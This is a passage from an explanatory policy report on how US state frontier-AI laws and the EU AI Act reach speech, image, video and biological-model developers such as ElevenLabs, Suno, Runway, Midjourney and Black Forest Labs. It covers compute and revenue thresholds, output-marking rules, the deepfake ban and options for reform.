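| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million | 72 hours | 1 January 2027; safety plans and yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU systemic-risk tier | Over 10^25 FLOP | None | Without undue delay | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

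New York's law was originally tougher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says these laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

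Most specialists don't publish their training compute, but a standard approximation gives an idea of it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training an 8-billion-parameter speech model once on a million hours of speech would take about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming 50 tokens per second of audio, or 180 billion tokens in total. This is less than one ten-thousandth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Reaching that threshold with the same model would take about 1.3 million years of audio.

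ElevenLabs may well pass the revenue test. Its ARR has reached $700 million, according to an unnamed person cited by Stanciuc. But the state laws count revenue over a calendar year, and ElevenLabs began 2026 with ARR of $330 million. If ARR rises steadily to about $730 million by the end of December, revenue for the year would be roughly the average, $530 million, which is barely enough to pass. The revenue test matters only if a company has passed the compute test, and ElevenLabs almost certainly hasn't.

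Video companies are harder to classify. Suppose an H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, and rents for $2.40 an hour. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would then cost about $167 million, and 10^25 about $17 million. Runway has raised roughly $860 million, enough to pay for either. If it passed 10^26, its revenue would still be too low for the full duties to apply, but it would have to publish information about its models and report incidents.

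These laws would do little about impersonation even if they covered every specialist. In all three states, a catastrophic risk means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that an AI commits with no meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes control. The fraud that cost three New Hampshire families about $20,000 falls far below that threshold.

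The EU's tier is more flexible. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which might work for a video generator. Safeguards aren't grounds for an exemption, because the Commission counts them as a way of managing the risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough.

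Fixed thresholds catch more companies as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the EU threshold as a relic of 2023 and says the Commission has not committed to updating it. Without an update, specialists could enter the systemic-risk tier with models far behind the leading ones.

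### Laws based on generality

The EU has a broader category of general-purpose models below the systemic-risk tier. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. That threshold is roughly the computing needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. This much computing would cost less than $200,000 at the rent assumed above, so most serious image and video developers have probably passed the threshold.

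The guidelines make an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well. They give these examples, all of which exceed the compute threshold:

| Model, trained with 10^24 FLOP | General-purpose? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turns text into speech | No | Generates language, but does only one narrow task |
| Writes music and sings the user's lyrics | No | Same |
| Transcribes speech | No | Same |
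| Sharpens or repairs images | No | Generates images, but does only one narrow task |
| Predicts the weather | No | Generates neither language nor pictures |
| A language model trained on varied text | Probably | Can do many different tasks |

The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A text-to-speech model can read an argument aloud without having to reason through it. Image and video generators have a narrower range of abilities than language models, but the Commission thinks they may still count as general-purpose because people can use them to make many different things.

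Midjourney, Runway and Black Forest Labs probably have general-purpose models, while ElevenLabs and Suno probably don't, although a cloned voice can be at least as dangerous as a picture. The duties on general-purpose models mostly concern documents and wouldn't stop someone from cloning a neighbour's voice. A developer must keep technical records, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

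The training-data summary required by the EU AI Act could be awkward for an image company that copyright owners are suing, such as Midjourney. Midjourney has until 2 August 2027 to comply for models it released in the EU before August 2025, but this extension doesn't cover newer models. Suno doesn't have to publish a summary if its model counts as narrow rather than general-purpose.

ElevenLabs could lose its exemption from general-purpose duties. In 2025 it was working on a single speech-to-speech model, which would have to reason in language and so would no longer do just one narrow task. A specialist that follows its customers into new products may take on these duties without getting any bigger.

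Developers that release open weights are exempt from the technical records and the documents for other companies if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model for free. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission excludes licences for non-commercial use only, and arrangements in which businesses pay but academics don't. Black Forest Labs publishes both non-commercial and paid commercial licence terms, so only the FLUX models it releases under a free licence qualify. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

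A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually has none of the duties that the EU AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the company takes on those duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and then only for those changes. A design firm that tunes FLUX on product photographs will be far below that threshold.

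The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's highest court can settle what the law means. But the Commission will enforce the law according to its own interpretation, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A €15 million fine would be at least 7% of revenue for a company with $200 million in revenue.

### Laws based on what people make

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to specialists of every size. Its four main duties depend on what the AI produces and who uses it:

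- The provider of a chatbot or voice agent must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.
- The provider of a generator must put machine-readable marks in its audio, images, video and text.
- Whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.
- Whoever publishes AI-written text to inform the public must usually disclose that too.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates all these rules from 2 August 2026, while Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2 December for marking. The dates differ because the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, gave systems already on the market four extra months. Suno v6 and Eleven v4 came out in September, so if they count as new systems, they had to mark their output from release.

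Under the guidelines on Article 50 that the Commission adopted on 20 July, a voice agent must disclose whom it is acting for as well as that it is an AI, according to Mayer Brown, so an insurer's telephone agent would have to name the insurer. The guidelines may waive marking for audio or video that people consume as it is generated, provided that marking isn't technically feasible and people know the content is artificial. ElevenLabs may find it hard to argue that marking isn't feasible because it advertises a watermark that adds no delay. Runway might have a better case for a world model that generates 24 frames a second.

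The guidelines also define deepfakes broadly. A realistic video can count even if the person or event in it never existed, as long as it could have. This would cover a convincing video of an invented flood. Runway's customer would have to label the video, and Runway would have to add the hidden mark.

A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies meet the marking rules. Its first draft, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking because no single method is reliable enough. It also called for developers of open-weight models to build marking into the weights.

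The Digital Omnibus also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material, or sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the Council, which represents EU governments, added the ban to the Commission's original proposal in March. That was two months after the scandal over xAI's Grok.

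The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers general image generators as well as apps that advertise "nudification". A general image generator breaks the rule if nudified images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards should match the state of the art and could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse.

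The ban also covers realistic imitations of a person's voice in sexual material, so it could apply to a case like voice actor Allegra Clark's. Speech companies that provide cloning in the EU now need to prevent this kind of misuse. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* therefore includes audio developers among those that should prioritize filtering training data and screening model inputs and outputs.

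Open-weight developers must plan for people who try to get around their safeguards. The preamble to the law refers to foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". A filter that a user can delete in a minute probably wouldn't be enough. A developer has a better defence if defeating the safeguards requires extensive retraining. Under the law, which corrections are reasonable also depends on how the developer distributes its model.

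American law on AI content is less uniform. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, applies to generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Their developers must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, let users add a visible or audible mark, and provide a free detector. Suno passes that threshold, with 2 million paying subscribers. Black Forest Labs may not, because most people use its models through other companies' products.

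The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' material have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law doesn't require developers to stop their models from making these images, and it covers only visual material. An explicit audio clip that uses a cloned voice could therefore break the EU ban but not this law.

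Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects voices as well as faces. People can sue a company over a tool whose main purpose or function is to copy someone's voice or likeness without permission. A website selling unauthorised celebrity voices would be easy to sue. ElevenLabs could answer that most of its customers use ready-made voices or clone voices with permission.

The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States. Its sponsors reintroduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2025. Its rule for tools is narrower than Tennessee's because it covers only products designed primarily to copy specific, named people without permission. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

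### How the laws apply to five specialists

| Rule | ElevenLabs | Suno | Midjourney | Runway | Black Forest Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Probably not; compute undisclosed | Depends on undisclosed compute | Depends on undisclosed compute |
| EU general-purpose duties | No, for text-to-speech | No | Probably | Probably | Probably; fewer for freely licensed models |
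| EU systemic-risk tier | No | No | Depends on undisclosed compute | Depends on undisclosed compute | Depends on undisclosed compute |
| EU marking rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes, but low risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California AI Transparency Act | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably | Depends on undisclosed user numbers |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule | Probably not | Little effect on songs | Possibly, for its public gallery | Probably not | Probably not |
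| ELVIS Act's rule for tools | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The EU's rules on output most clearly reach all five companies and come closest to addressing the harm these companies can cause. But none of the laws in the table generally requires a speech company to check that a person agreed to have their voice cloned. The EU rules require the clip to be marked afterwards, and the ELVIS Act lets the victim sue. ElevenLabs' live consent test for professional clones is still largely voluntary.

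General labs may face stricter rules than specialists for a similar product. California's law adds the computing used to train an original model to the computing used for later changes. If Google built a speech model by fine-tuning a Gemini model that had passed 10^26 FLOP, the new model would pass that threshold too. ElevenLabs could build an equally good speech model from scratch and stay far below that threshold. However, Google could argue that a model that only produces speech isn't "designed for generality of output".

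### Small biological models

Compute thresholds have a more serious weakness in biology. Biological-sequence models learn from DNA or protein data much as a language model learns from text, and some can propose new sequences. These models could help researchers design medicines, but some could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its academic partners, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about half as much. Both are among the largest models of their kind, but neither used more than about 2% of the American threshold. At the rental price assumed above, training Evo 2 would cost a little over $3 million.

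California's law lists help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't cover either model. The EU's general-purpose test would probably exclude them too, because they don't generate language or images. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and universities produce many biological models. A 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

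Developers have rarely filled the gap themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed about 375 biological models in 2025 and found that only 3% had any safeguards. Many of the models do harmless jobs and need no safeguards, so that figure overstates the problem. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, examined 57 leading tools more closely. It placed 13 in the category of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open.

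These surveys show that training compute is a poor guide to danger when a model has one specialised ability. The California legislature anticipated this problem, writing that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that it might then need to pass further laws. The surveys don't show that anyone has used one of these tools to cause harm, and making a pathogen still takes materials and laboratory skill.

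### Proposals for reform

Governments could attach duties to risky uses, whatever the size of the model. For example, they could require any company that offers voice cloning to verify the speaker's consent. This would suit speech models better than a compute threshold, and it would help prevent companies from competing by weakening their safeguards.

The cost would weigh more on small companies. If a consent system cost $500,000 a year regardless of company size (an invented figure), ElevenLabs would spend less than 0.1% of its annual recurring revenue on it, but a start-up with $5 million of revenue would spend 10%. California's million-user threshold exempts small companies, including any small website that caters to fraudsters. The EU applies its marking rules to everyone but gives small companies lower maximum fines. For voice cloning, governments could reduce the cost by providing free,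 tested software for the consent check, much like Hugging Face's example code.

A second option is to regulate models by what they can do. A tester could give a speech model 30 seconds of a volunteer's voice and measure how often listeners, or a bank's voice-recognition system, mistake the clone for the volunteer. Models above a set score would need a consent check. The test would be fairly cheap and would identify even a small model that clones voices very well.

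A drawback of capability tests is that developers learn the results only after training a model, whereas they can estimate its compute before training begins. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can know in advance that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can check. Compute is easier for developers to predict, but few companies publish it, so capability is easier for outsiders to check because anyone with access to a model can test it. Biological tests would be more expensive and would need experts who can run them safely.

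Laws could also put duties on companies that distribute models. From January 2027, California will bar websites that host downloadable generators from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required marks. This could have a large effect, since eight of the ten Hugging Face systems that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested produced unmarked pictures. In biology, the equivalent is to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. One seller can check designs from hundreds of models, including those whose developers ignore the law.

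Distributors may respond by removing anything they are unsure about. Black Forest Labs has the resources to show that its model complies, but a student who shares an unusual model for free probably doesn't. The rule also can't reach copies people have already downloaded or share directly with each other.

At the June 2026 G7 summit, Black Forest Labs' chief executive, Robin Rombach, made the case for protecting openness. He told world leaders that businesses should be able to build their own AI systems "rather than renting them from a handful of companies", and that AI progressed because researchers shared their work, including the transformer design behind today's language models. He argued that suppressing open models would leave countries dependent on a few suppliers for essential technology.

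Rombach also admitted that people can modify open models to make "deeply harmful content" and that developers may struggle to withdraw a model after release. He supported targeted rules and praised American, European and British efforts against sexual deepfakes. He said Black Forest Labs' latest open models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities to sexual deepfakes and child abuse material as open models from big technology companies, though he didn't describe the test.

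Black Forest Labs has a commercial interest in this argument, because free models attract developers who may later pay for a licence. But dependence on a few suppliers is a real problem, as OpenAI showed when it closed Sora to the companies that had built on it. The argument is much stronger against rules that would stop developers from publishing weights at all than against a duty to clean training data and test a model before release. Black Forest Labs says it can already do this cleaning and testing well with about 100 staff.
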